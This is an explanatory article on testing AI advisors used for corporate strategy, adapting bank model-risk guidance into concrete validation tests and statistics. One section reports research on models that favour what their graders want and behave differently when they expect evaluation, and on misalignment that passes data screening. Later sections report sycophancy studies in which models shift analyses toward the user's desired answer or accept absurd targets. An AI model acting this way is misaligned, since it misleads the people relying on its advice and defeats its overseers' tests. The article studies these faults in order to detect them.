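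The most detailed federal step so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI. The framework covers generative and agentic systems, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Banks therefore still have no standard to fill the gap left in April.

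The framework's most useful idea for other organizations is to classify a system more by the consequences of failure, how much authority people have given it and how closely they supervise it than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that reversibility can affect the classification. Banks may also adapt their validation to models that give varying answers or that vendors keep updating.

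Britain's rules cover a broader range of models but a narrower range of firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wrote its principles for all types of model, as its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) confirms. But the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies them only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models.

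Canada will go furthest when *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to DWW. Firms asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI deliberately kept the definition broad. An advisor that recommends in plain prose that a bank close a branch would therefore seem to count as a model in Canada, while the American guidance would exclude it.

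### From guidance to tests

The table turns each element of the bank guidance into something the appliance maker could do in an ordinary year.

| Element | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | Add up the money committed last year on papers that used the advisor, and note where its ranking was the default | A risk tier for each use, with the reason |
| Inventory | Trace five recent board papers back to the model, version and instructions behind them | One entry per use, and a list of papers nobody could trace |
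| Conceptual soundness | Change one fact in a file and see whether the estimate moves by the right amount | Both files, the expected change and the actual change |
| Outcomes analysis | Score dated forecasts against results | Each forecast, its date, the result and the score |
| Monitoring | Rerun a fixed set of cases every quarter, and follow up decisions where managers overruled the advisor | Changed answers, overrides and how they turned out |
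| Vendor models | Ask the vendor for its test results and known limits, then test the model on the firm's own files | The vendor's claims beside the firm's results |
| Aggregate risk | Reverse one shared assumption in every pending decision | The combined effect on the firm's plans |
| Effective challenge | Give reviewers files with planted errors | The share they found, and what the firm changed after real reviews |

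The materiality test will sometimes show that a tool has become a strategic advisor without anyone deciding that it should. Staff may have bought an assistant to summarize meetings and later pasted its cost comparison into the board paper on the factory, so a €30 million closure now depends partly on its output. The inventory test can find the same problem by starting with the decision and working back to the tools used. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a bank's inventory to list each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions and responsible staff, and how long the model should remain valid. For an AI advisor, the entry also needs the exact version, the instructions, the data it can reach and whether it can search the web.

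The check for conceptual soundness changes most when it is applied to an AI advisor, because the appliance maker has no equations to read in a commercial AI model. For vendor models with hidden workings, the 2011 guidance recommends relying more on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. Suppose wages account for €8 million of the yearly saving from closing the factory. If an analyst raises the wages in the file by 10%, the estimated saving should rise by about €0.8 million. If the estimate does not change, the advisor is probably not using the wage figure, and if it rises by €3 million, the advisor is unstable.

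One run of each file isn't enough, because the advisor's answers vary even when the file doesn't change. In the earlier example they ranged from €12 million to €14 million, with a typical scatter of about €0.8 million. The analyst needs around sixteen runs of each file to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. The runs cost little, and a human expert would remember the first file, so this is one of the few tests that are easier to run on an AI advisor than on a person.

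Aggregate risk comes from assumptions that several models or decisions share. Suppose the advisor assumed that energy would get cheaper when it advised on the factory, a warehouse and a supplier. The analyst reruns all three with higher energy prices, and the expected savings fall by €2 million, €1 million and €1.5 million a year. The firm stands to lose €4.5 million a year from one mistaken assumption, a total that separate board papers would never show. Three unrelated mistakes of those sizes would typically add up to about €2.7 million (√(2² + 1² + 1.5²)).

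As part of monitoring, when managers overrule the advisor, the firm should score both its forecast and theirs against the result. The 2011 guidance treats frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that the model needs revision. Overrides that usually make the forecasts worse suggest a problem with the managers' judgment instead.

### Effective challenge in practice

The appliance maker could ask a plant engineer and a finance analyst to review the advisor. Neither should have chosen the product or work for the executive who wants the factory closed. They need paid time for the job and, if they find a serious fault, the authority to keep the advisor out of board papers until someone fixes it. The 2026 text puts more weight on the rigor of a review than on the reviewers' place in the organization, which suits a firm too small for a separate department. But independence still matters.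 A second copy of the advisor can check the arithmetic, but it will tend to miss whatever the first copy missed.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned in 2011 that people who use a model rarely question results that benefit them. Kwak gave the same explanation for why JPMorgan's spreadsheet error was not caught. Reviewers can correct for this by picking some files at random, so that welcome recommendations are checked as closely as unwelcome ones.

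To test whether the reviewers can find errors, a colleague might take ten old files and plant one mistake in each, such as a saving counted twice or a transport cost in the wrong currency. If the reviewers find only three, their approval of a real file is worth little. This tests the reviewers' competence but not their influence, which the firm can measure by counting how often a review has led it to change the advisor, restrict its use or reopen a decision. A year without any such change could mean that the advisor is excellent, but that is hard to believe if the reviewers missed most of the planted errors.

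### Why eight decisions a year are too few

Outcomes analysis is the strongest check in banking, because a lender can compare thousands of predictions with repayments. Suppose the appliance maker counts a recommendation as right if the project meets its target within three years, and that random advice would be right half the time. It wants no more than a 5% chance of passing an advisor that is merely guessing. It also wants an 80% chance of passing one that is truly right 70% of the time. The number of decisions it needs is

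n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. The square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong result varies under each success rate. The advisor passes if at least 24 of its 37 recommendations turn out right.

A firm that makes eight strategic decisions a year needs more than four and a half years to make 37, and the last results arrive three years after that. By then the vendor will almost certainly have replaced the model, so the firm's report will cover a model it can no longer buy.

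Guessing is also a low standard, so it is more useful to compare the advisor with the firm's managers. If the managers are right 60% of the time and the advisor 70%, it takes about 142 decisions, or nearly 18 years, to tell them apart. Both figures assume independent results, so a recession that ruins several projects at once would make the wait longer.

Bank regulators faced a milder form of this problem with models that forecast many years ahead. Their 2011 guidance recommends supplementing the full comparison of forecasts with outcomes by using "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. If a bank lacks the data for a proper test, its senior managers should know this whenever they use the model.

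### Scoring smaller forecasts

The appliance maker can get early warnings by having the advisor make ten dated forecasts for each decision. For the factory, the advisor might give probabilities that at least 60 workers will accept the severance offer by June, that the new tooling will cost less than €8 million, and that another plant will be making the heating element by October. Eight decisions a year would produce 80 results.

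These results contain less information than 80 independent ones, because forecasts about the same project tend to fail together. The formula for the effective number of advisors also gives the effective number of results. If results within a project correlate at 0.2, ten forecasts contain as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6 independent ones, so the firm collects the equivalent of about 29 independent results a year and reaches 37 in roughly 15 months. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs about two and a half years.

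Smaller forecasts also make it possible to test calibration. If the advisor gives each of 40 unrelated events a 90% probability, about four should fail to happen. A well-calibrated advisor would see eight or more failures only about 4% of the time, so eight is a reasonable threshold for concern. If the events it rates at 90% actually happen 75% of the time, the test will reach that threshold about 82% of the time.

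An advisor can predict every step of a closure correctly and still be wrong to recommend it, which is the weakness of this remedy. The forecasts should therefore cover the facts the decision depends on, which for the factory include tooling costs and the transfer date but not the number of press articles about the closure. Someone other than the advisor's owner should choose the questions in advance, or too many will be easy and the score will be inflated.

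### Cases the model has not read about

Past decisions can be unreliable test cases because a model asked whether a famous merger will succeed may repeat the outcome from its training data. Removing the names helps only a little, since the industry, date and price can be enough to identify the deal. An analyst can ask the model which company the file describes and drop the case if it answers correctly.

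A firm can avoid this problem, as the Kickstarter tournament did, by using cases whose results became known after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. The decision can be older. If a plant closed in 2023 and its three-year results came out in late 2026, the case is usable for a model whose training data end at the start of 2026, provided that early reports didn't reveal the outcome. The analyst also has to switch off web search and remove every document written after the decision.

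Internal projects are safer test cases than public ones because their results may never have left the company, but a file assembled years later often contains hints about the outcome. If the only surviving cost estimate is the one that proved right, the advisor will look better than it would have at the time. The firm can prevent this by saving the complete file, including disputed estimates, on the day of each decision.

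The firm also has to keep adding new test cases, because the next version of the model may have been trained on the outcomes of last year's public ones.

### When the vendor changes the model

The appliance maker rents its advisor, so the vendor may update the model, alter its hidden instructions or withdraw it, whereas a bank that builds its own lending model decides when to change it. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should get test results and known limitations from their vendors, validate their own use of the product and have a plan in case it becomes unavailable. American regulators are now revising their advice on suppliers more generally. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to respond in November.

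The firm's contract should let it stay on a fixed version, require notice before that version is withdrawn, and allow a period in which the firm can run the old and new versions together. The firm can then run the same 40 test cases on both. It should first run the old version twice to see how many recommendations change by chance. If three change between two runs of the old version and twelve change between the old and new ones, the firm can conclude, without waiting to see how its decisions turn out, that the update has probably altered the advice.

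To find out whether the new version is better, the firm needs cases with known results, and only cases where the two versions disagree are useful. Suppose they disagree on twelve and the new version is right on ten. If the two were equally good, the new one would be right on ten or more only about 2% of the time (79/4,096). The firm would learn almost nothing from a seven-to-five split, and should then keep the new version in a limited role until more results arrive.

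The firm needs this retest even when the vendor has improved the model in general. A version that is better at programming may be no better at judging factories, just as benchmark scores were a poor guide in the Kickstarter tournament. The firm should also retest after changing its own instructions or data, since either can alter the advice as much as a new model does. It needs to record the version and instructions with each recommendation, or it will be averaging the results of several advisors.

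### Faults that good scores can hide

All these tests assume that the advisor behaves the same way when it writes a board paper as when it is being tested. Training can undermine that assumption. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues found that versions of an OpenAI model from later in a training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted when users or developers wanted something else. An advisor with this tendency could do well on the firm's test cases because it has learned what graders reward, but serve the firm less well on a question it doesn't expect anyone to score.

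The vendor's own checks may miss such a fault. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A vendor's truthful assurance that it screened its data therefore doesn't rule out the problem. Neither experiment measured strategic advice, so nobody knows how often a commercial advisor has a fault of this kind or what it would cost a firm.

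The appliance maker can make its tests harder to recognize by sending half of the cases as ordinary requests from ordinary staff accounts. For comparison, it can label the other half as an evaluation. With 50 cases in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% on the labelled cases to 70% on the disguised ones. It would usually miss a fall of a few percentage points, and it would miss a fault that appears only in rare situations, such as a decision that affects the vendor itself. Rewording a question to see whether the advisor flatters the person asking is a separate test for sycophancy.

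A good test record is thus a reason to trust the advisor on work like the test cases, but a weaker reason to give it authority over large, unusual decisions. The OCC's approach of classifying uses by their consequences helps most here, because the firm can see that a hidden fault would do more harm in a decision to close a factory than in a first ranking of 200 acquisition targets, even if it doesn't know how likely the fault is.

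### Whether the testing becomes paperwork

Critics can argue that model risk management mostly produces documents. JPMorgan approved its faulty value-at-risk model about nine months after the 2011 guidance appeared, even though a review group was in place and the model's defects were on record. Under that guidance, a bank should use a model with significant deficiencies only under very tight constraints until it has fixed them. The OCC presents the 2026 revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Others think regulators have relaxed oversight too much. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent limits on examiners' criticism of banks, partly because of risks from AI.

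The JPMorgan case only partly supports the critics, because the review did find the defects. An approval that expired automatically unless someone fixed those defects might have helped, but more documents would not have.

The objection is strongest for minor uses. An assistant that tidies the wording of board papers doesn't need 40 test cases, and a firm that demands them will teach its staff to fill in forms without thinking. Long validation reports can also make an advisor look better proven than it is, especially if they bury the fact that the firm has too few results to judge its recommendations. The board paper should state that limitation next to the recommendation.

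Testing costs little compared with the stakes of a large decision. Suppose preparing and scoring 40 cases takes two weeks and costs €10,000. If the advisor may be overstating the savings from a closure by €3 million a year, the testing pays for itself within a year if it has at least a 1 in 300 chance of preventing that loss. To limit the work, the firm can skip any test whose result would not change how it uses the advisor. If a bad result would lead it to withdraw the advisor, it should write down the failing score before anyone sees the answers, because an executive who already likes the recommendation will find it easy to explain away a bad score.

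## Putting the question and weighing the answer

An advisor with a good test record can still give a poor answer to a badly worded question. If the appliance maker's finance director asks whether to close the old factory, she may get different figures than if she asks for help in showing that it should close, even with the same file. She then has to decide how much those figures should change her view. Experiments suggest that AI advice raises people's confidence more reliably than it improves their judgment.

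### How a stated goal changes the analysis

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether AI models reach a different conclusion from the same data when the user reveals which conclusion she wants. They generated five years of monthly prices for six departments at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged during that time. Because they created the data, they knew the right answer. The mergers eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The average rise across all six was about 4.2% by the end of the period. A competent but simple analysis finds only about 2%, because it includes months before the increases had taken full effect.

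Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data by writing and running code. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In a second version, the researchers asked the model to show that hospitals raise prices, and in a third, to show that they do not. They ran each prompt 30 times on most models and 15 times on Google's, which cost more to run. They repeated the exercise with the same data relabelled as shop revenues, for a total of 2,160 answers.

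The most accurate models tended to shift most. When the prompt asked for evidence that prices had not risen, the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 fell sharply toward zero. When it asked them to show that prices had risen, their estimates generally increased. The same pattern appeared in the shop data.

The wording also affected the choice of method. Models were generally most likely to use fixed effects, a standard way of allowing for lasting differences between hospitals, when the prompt was neutral. Few models allowed for the gradual build-up of the price rises, and those that did were mostly top models responding to a request to show a rise. Doing so is correct here, but it also increases the estimated effect. A leading question can therefore change the answer by steering a model towards a defensible method, and a reviewer who checks only whether the method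 is acceptable will find nothing wrong.

### What the stability score leaves out

Allen and Peterson scored accuracy by the typical gap between a model's estimates for the departments and the true effects, using only the neutral prompt. They scored stability by how much the estimates fell when the prompt asked for evidence of no rise:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

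If a model estimates 4% under the neutral prompt and 1% under pressure, its shift is 0.75. A shift of 0 means the estimate did not change under pressure. The researchers averaged the shifts across departments. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable.

They offer two explanations. A model that knows more methods has more ways to reach the result the user wants. A more capable model may also be better at working out what that result is, especially if its training rewarded answers that people liked. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since a model that understands the evidence better might be harder to sway.

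The score could distort this relationship. A model that wrongly reports no effect under both prompts has a shift of zero, so it looks perfectly stable. In the three departments with no true effect, an accurate model's neutral estimate will be close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a trivial change into a huge shift. The raw estimates don't have this problem, and they also show the leading models moving toward the requested answer. The movement is therefore better established than the exact ranking of the models, and 14 models from four companies are too few to support a general law.

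Another objection is that someone who asks an assistant to "show" something may want an advocate. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimates. That is the right standard for a finance director who will copy the figure into a board paper. But they coded the answers only for estimates, statistical significance and methods, not for warnings, so the study does not show how often a model warned the user that the data contradicted what they had asked it to show.

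None of this is a good reason to choose a weaker model, because an organization can control how it words a question but can't supply accuracy that the model lacks. It is harder to keep other material from revealing the desired answer. A file called "closure business case", standing instructions that describe a cost-cutting programme, or an earlier message in the same conversation might have the same effect as the word "show", although the experiment tested only the prompt.

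### Vague and flawed instructions

A question that states no goal can still be too vague to answer well. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 management problems with three ambiguities in each, such as a demand for "broad market adoption" with no definition. They asked four models to identify the types of ambiguity in each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 96% correct, and DeepSeek 3.2 did worst, with 83%.

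Management experts then answered Gemini's clarifying questions, and Gemini advised on each problem with three, one or none of the ambiguities remaining. Its average score for respecting the constraints in the problem was 3.2 out of 5 with all three ambiguities and 4.5 with none. Clear constraints are also easier for a judge to check, which may explain some of that gain. The judge was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores correlated at 0.72 with the average ratings of 16 managers.

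The ambiguities did not detectably change how easy the advice looked to carry out. A manager who asks a vague question can therefore receive a plan that fills in missing facts with guesses but seems as practical as one based on a clear question.

The same researchers tested sycophancy by putting a deliberate flaw into each of three problems:

- One defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant for the whole world as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected, while GPT-5.1, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the target.
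- Another demanded that half of the customers who buy a product in bottles switch to tubes, with no fall in bottle sales. Claude and Gemini objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the conflict but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek went along with it.
- The last told the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline. Every model except DeepSeek refused.

Twelve verdicts are far too few to rank the models. The demand about bottles isn't strictly impossible, because the firm could find new bottle customers, so GPT-5.1's attempt to rework the goal may have been sensible. Still, three of the four models accepted an absurd target, though the same number refused to help with a lie. Executives set unrealistic targets far more often than they order a fraud, so most of the models failed on the more common kind of request.

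The appliance maker can reduce this risk by asking the advisor to list undefined or conflicting terms before it recommends anything. For example, the board's target is for the closure to pay for itself within three years, but the three years could start when the board announces the closure or when production stops. A nine-month gap between those dates could decide whether the closure meets the target.

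### How ChatGPT moved a share price forecast

Even when the question is clear and neutral, the person reading the answer can give it too much weight. In an experiment described in Harvard Business Review (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Each looked at a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast. Half then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

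*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate.

Because participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or talk to colleagues, the experiment is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT led to higher forecasts. It is weak evidence about accuracy, because it covered only one stock. If Nvidia's shares had finished well above most of the forecasts, the extra $5.11 would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. Only a test on many stocks could show whether raising forecasts in this way usually makes them less accurate. The ChatGPT model also had no live market data, which a firm can give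 its own advisor.

The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, and the ChatGPT users became more likely to give them. A forecast of $142.37 suggests more precision than one of $140, but some participants may have copied the format of the chatbot's answer. A better measure would be how often the actual price fell inside a range the participants gave, though this would require many more forecasts.

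### When extra confidence is justified

The trial with 976 managers in *Beyond Black Boxes* measured confidence more directly. Participants wrote a plan for a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then revised the plan and both ratings alone, with GPT-4o, or with the specialised system of three AI assistants. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision, without knowing who had used AI.

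The table shows how much more each group's ratings rose than those of comparable people who worked alone. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p above 0.05).

| Participants and tool | Own estimate of success | Own confidence (1–7) | Experts' rating of quality (1–5) | Experts' estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, GPT-4o | +1.7 points* | +0.21 | +0.26 | +6.2 points |
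| Everyone, three assistants | +3.3 points | +0.23 | −0.03* | −0.9 points* |
| Ten or more years as a manager, GPT-4o | +0.8 points* | +0.23* | +0.20* | +6.2 points* |
| Ten or more years as a manager, three assistants | +4.0 points* | +0.39 | +0.42 | +5.2 points* |
| PhD, GPT-4o | +4.7 points | +0.12* | +0.55* | +15.9 points |
| PhD, three assistants | +8.4 points | −0.06* | +0.16* | +5.0 points* |

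Greater confidence is a mistake only if the plan has not improved enough to justify it. With GPT-4o, participants' estimates of success rose by less than the experts' estimates, so the increase in confidence looks reasonable. With the three assistants, participants became more optimistic although the experts saw no improvement. But participants were probably too optimistic even before they had help, when they gave their plans an average 63% chance of success. That is high for a new company with such a demanding goal.

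*Beyond Black Boxes* says that experienced managers improved their plans with the three assistants without inflated confidence, but in its results their confidence rose by 0.39 points, more than for participants as a whole. Since their plans also improved, some of that rise may have been justified. The mismatch among people with PhDs arose with the three assistants, whereas with GPT-4o the experts rated their plans' chances much higher. Only 184 participants had ten years' experience as managers and only 113 had PhDs, so these differences may not hold up in a larger trial. Nobody built any of the startups, so even the experts' ratings are only opinions about what would have worked.

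The participants' messages may help explain the difference. Among people with PhDs, 64% of those using the three assistants asked only one question, compared with 34% of those using GPT-4o. Experienced managers who used the three assistants were more likely to ask for their own ideas to be evaluated or improved. This suggests that it helps to question an advisor repeatedly about a plan instead of asking it to write one, but doesn't prove it, because the participants chose how to use the system.

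Warning people about an advisor's limits may not solve the problem. In a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, the consulting firm BCG gave some participants an overview of how to prompt the model and where it was weak. These participants did considerably worse than untrained GPT-4 users on a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. McGlauflin (2023) reported that the training took 30 minutes and attributed the result to overconfidence. GPT-4 is now old, but a short course could make people overconfident about a newer model too.

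### Trusting the advisor without following it

People can also rate an advisor highly and then ignore it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About a quarter of the 572 participants acted as the human advisors.

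Participants rated the AI advisors as more rational and more trustworthy than the human ones, by nearly a standard deviation on each measure. But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The advice may still have had an effect, since talking to the AI could plausibly have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1 compared with no advice. People may also have firmer views about giving away their own money than a board has about an unfamiliar market.

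In the chats, the AI advisors affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. They never openly challenged it, and the human advisors did so only 3% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But the amounts it suggested in conversations averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model was adapting to the person it was talking to.

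If strategic advice works the same way, the appliance maker's advisor could recommend one thing in a test and another after the chief executive has spent twenty minutes explaining his plans, and he might not notice the change. Participants recognised that the AI was more inclined to agree with them but trusted it more anyway, and those who found their advisor more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative. Length is not a sign of quality either. The AI advisors wrote about 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote about 65. In Ozturk Birim and colleagues' experiment, the advice looked equally practical whether or not Gemini had been guessing.

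### What overconfidence costs

A firm can replace these impressions with a score if the advisor states probabilities. Suppose an advisor makes ten recommendations, gives each a 90% chance of success, and is right six times. Each success adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

If the advisor had said 60% every time, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Always saying 50%, which requires no knowledge of the subject, scores 0.25. The confident advisor therefore scores worse than one that always says 50%, even though it was right more often than not.

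The general formula shows where the penalty comes from. If an advisor always states the probability p and the events happen with frequency f, its average score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first term on the right, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated probability matches the frequency. The second, here 0.3² = 0.09, is the penalty for stating a probability that is too high or too low. An advisor minimises its expected score by stating the probability it believes, which is why forecasters use this measure.

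Overconfidence can also reverse a decision. Suppose a project earns €6 million if it works and loses €14 million if it fails, so it breaks even at a 70% chance of success. At the stated 90%, the expected gain is €4 million (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14). At the true 60%, the expected loss is €2 million (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 14 = −2).

Ten results can give a firm reason to suspect that its advisor is overconfident, but not a precise measure of by how much. If the advisor's 90% forecasts were well calibrated and independent, it would be right six times or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time. But six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Until the firm has more results, it can check whether the project would still be worthwhile if the true chance of success were 60%. If it would, the board doesn't need to settle which figure is right.

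Telling the advisor to be less optimistic does not replace this record. In a talk summarised by Princeton (2026), Clifton Green described AI models that forecast share returns too optimistically. People become less optimistic when they assign chances to several ranges of returns instead of naming one figure, but this method did not help the models. Pointing the models to research on the bias also made little difference. They estimated the low returns that occur one month in ten reasonably well, but underestimated the equivalent high returns. A firm should therefore check each end of a stated range separately, since one can be reliable when the other is wrong.

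### Letting the advisor decline to answer

An advisor may do less harm if it can say that it has no useful recommendation. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react to this by having 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI advisor. About half had an advisor that always gave a recommendation. The others were told that theirs would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the advisor's choice on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

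Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, abstaining raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment, and welcome fewer interruptions. Another possible explanation is that some of them were reacting to needless corrections. On the two decisions where the abstaining advisor stayed silent, the advisor that always answered recommended an alternative that was just as good as the best option, even to people who had already chosen well.

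The advisor abstained at random, and all the advice in the experiment was sound. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an advisor that seems selective, but it can't show whether an AI model can abstain at the right times. The experts became more willing to accept advice even though the abstentions carried no information, which suggests that a vendor could make an advisor more persuasive in the same way without making it more accurate.

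The appliance maker can check whether its own advisor abstains for good reasons. Suppose the advisor answers 30 of 40 test cases and declines the other ten, and an analyst then has it answer those ten too. If it is right on 24 of the 30 cases it chose to answer but only four of the ten it declined, it probably tends to decline cases it would get wrong, since random abstention would produce a gap that large in this direction only about 3% of the time. If it is right on eight of the ten, its accuracy is the same 80% in both groups, and abstaining only withholds good advice.

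The firm also has to decide how confident the advisor should be before it answers. If a wrong recommendation would lose the firm three times what a right one would gain, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 3/(1 + 3) = 75%. This rule depends on the advisor being well calibrated. An advisor that reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will answer many questions it should have declined.

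### A procedure for one decision

The finance director could use the steps below to apply these findings to the factory. The last column shows how far researchers have tested each step.

| Step | For the factory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear up the question | Ask which terms are undefined or in conflict, and settle them first | Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested this, and the advice followed constraints better |
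| Use neutral wording | Ask for a comparison of closing, converting and keeping the plant | Allen and Peterson tested this on data analysis, where leading prompts shifted the estimates |
| Reverse the question | In separate conversations, ask for the case for closing and the case for keeping | Allen and Peterson recommend comparing such prompts, but did not test whether this improves decisions |
| Repeat the runs | Ask each version five times in fresh conversations | Doshi and colleagues found that combined ratings matched experts' opinions better |
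| Ask for a probability and a reason to change course | Get the chance of payback within three years, and the fact that would reverse the advice | Princeton reports that asking for ranges did not cure models' optimism; none of these experiments tested the second request |
| Log the forecast | Save the question, answer, model version and date before the vote | Scoring requires this, but none of these experiments tested whether it improves decisions |
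| Allow the advisor to abstain | State how sure it must be before it recommends anything | Wolczynski and colleagues tested people's reactions, but not the advisor's judgment |

Even neutral wording can mention only one possible result, as "Determine whether hospitals raise prices" and "should we close the factory?" both do. Instead, Allen and Peterson suggest asking what the evidence supports. The finance director could ask how each of the three options would change yearly profit, and which figures came from the file and which the advisor assumed. Someone with no stake in the closure should write the question and vary the order of the options between runs, since order alone can change a recommendation.

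Repeating a question in fresh conversations shows how much the answer varies by chance. Pressing one chatbot until it becomes more helpful, as the chief executive of the games company Krafton did with ChatGPT, is different because continued pressure in one conversation gives the chatbot more information about what the user wants to hear.

Suppose the finance director collects five answers to each version of the question. The estimated saving averages €13 million a year with the neutral wording, €15 million when she asks for the case for closing the plant and €7 million when she asks for the case for keeping it. Answers to the same question vary by about €0.8 million, so if the wording had no effect, two averages of five would differ by more than €1 million only about 5% of the time. The wording therefore probably caused both shifts.

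As with the dispute over tooling costs, finding and checking the assumption behind the difference is more useful than averaging the two leading answers. If the estimates had barely moved, the director would know that the advisor's answer was stable, but it could still be €3 million too high under every wording.

Asking what would reverse the recommendation gives her a similar check. Closure costs €30 million up front and would save €13 million a year, or €39 million in three years. The advisor should be able to work out that closure misses the board's target if the tooling costs more than the €9 million difference. If it can name only vague risks such as "market conditions", its recommendation probably isn't based closely on the facts in the file.

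Before she reads the answers, the finance director should write down her own estimate of the chance that closure will pay for itself in time. This will show her how much her estimate changes after she reads them. It won't stop the advisor from influencing her, since everyone in the Nvidia experiment made a private forecast first and the ChatGPT users still changed theirs. If she goes from 40% to 80%, she should be able to name the fact that changed her mind, and a colleague should be able to check it.

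## Keeping people able and willing to disagree

A colleague can check the fact that changed the finance director's mind only if they still understand the factory and are prepared to speak up. Most research on disagreement in groups predates AI advisors. The newer experiments last a few hours or a day, so they can't show what years of relying on one advisor would do to a management team.

### How disagreement could disappear

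A trusted advisor could silence people without anyone intending it, in five steps. Some of them have better evidence than others.

1. Staff read the advisor's answer before they have one of their own. The Nvidia experiment supports this step, and people who have not written down a forecast first probably move further than its participants did.
2. Objectors have to refute a long, fluent analysis. In a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, found that people working alone with AI wrote proposals more than twice as long as people without it, in 16% less time. Checking a proposal has not become cheaper at the same rate. It is an inference that this discourages objectors.
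3. People keep private knowledge to themselves. Experiments on groups without AI show this clearly, but it is an inference that an AI report makes it worse.
4. The firm stops paying for independent analysis. This is also an inference. The saving is immediate, while the loss becomes visible only when the advisor is wrong.
5. Skill fades, because nobody practises. The evidence here is weak. Hill cites a survey that links knowledge workers' confidence in generative AI to how much critical thinking they report, but notes that it cannot show that AI causes a decline.

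The last two steps would be the hardest to reverse, because a firm without its own analysts cannot easily find out that it needs them.

### Groupthink and its critics

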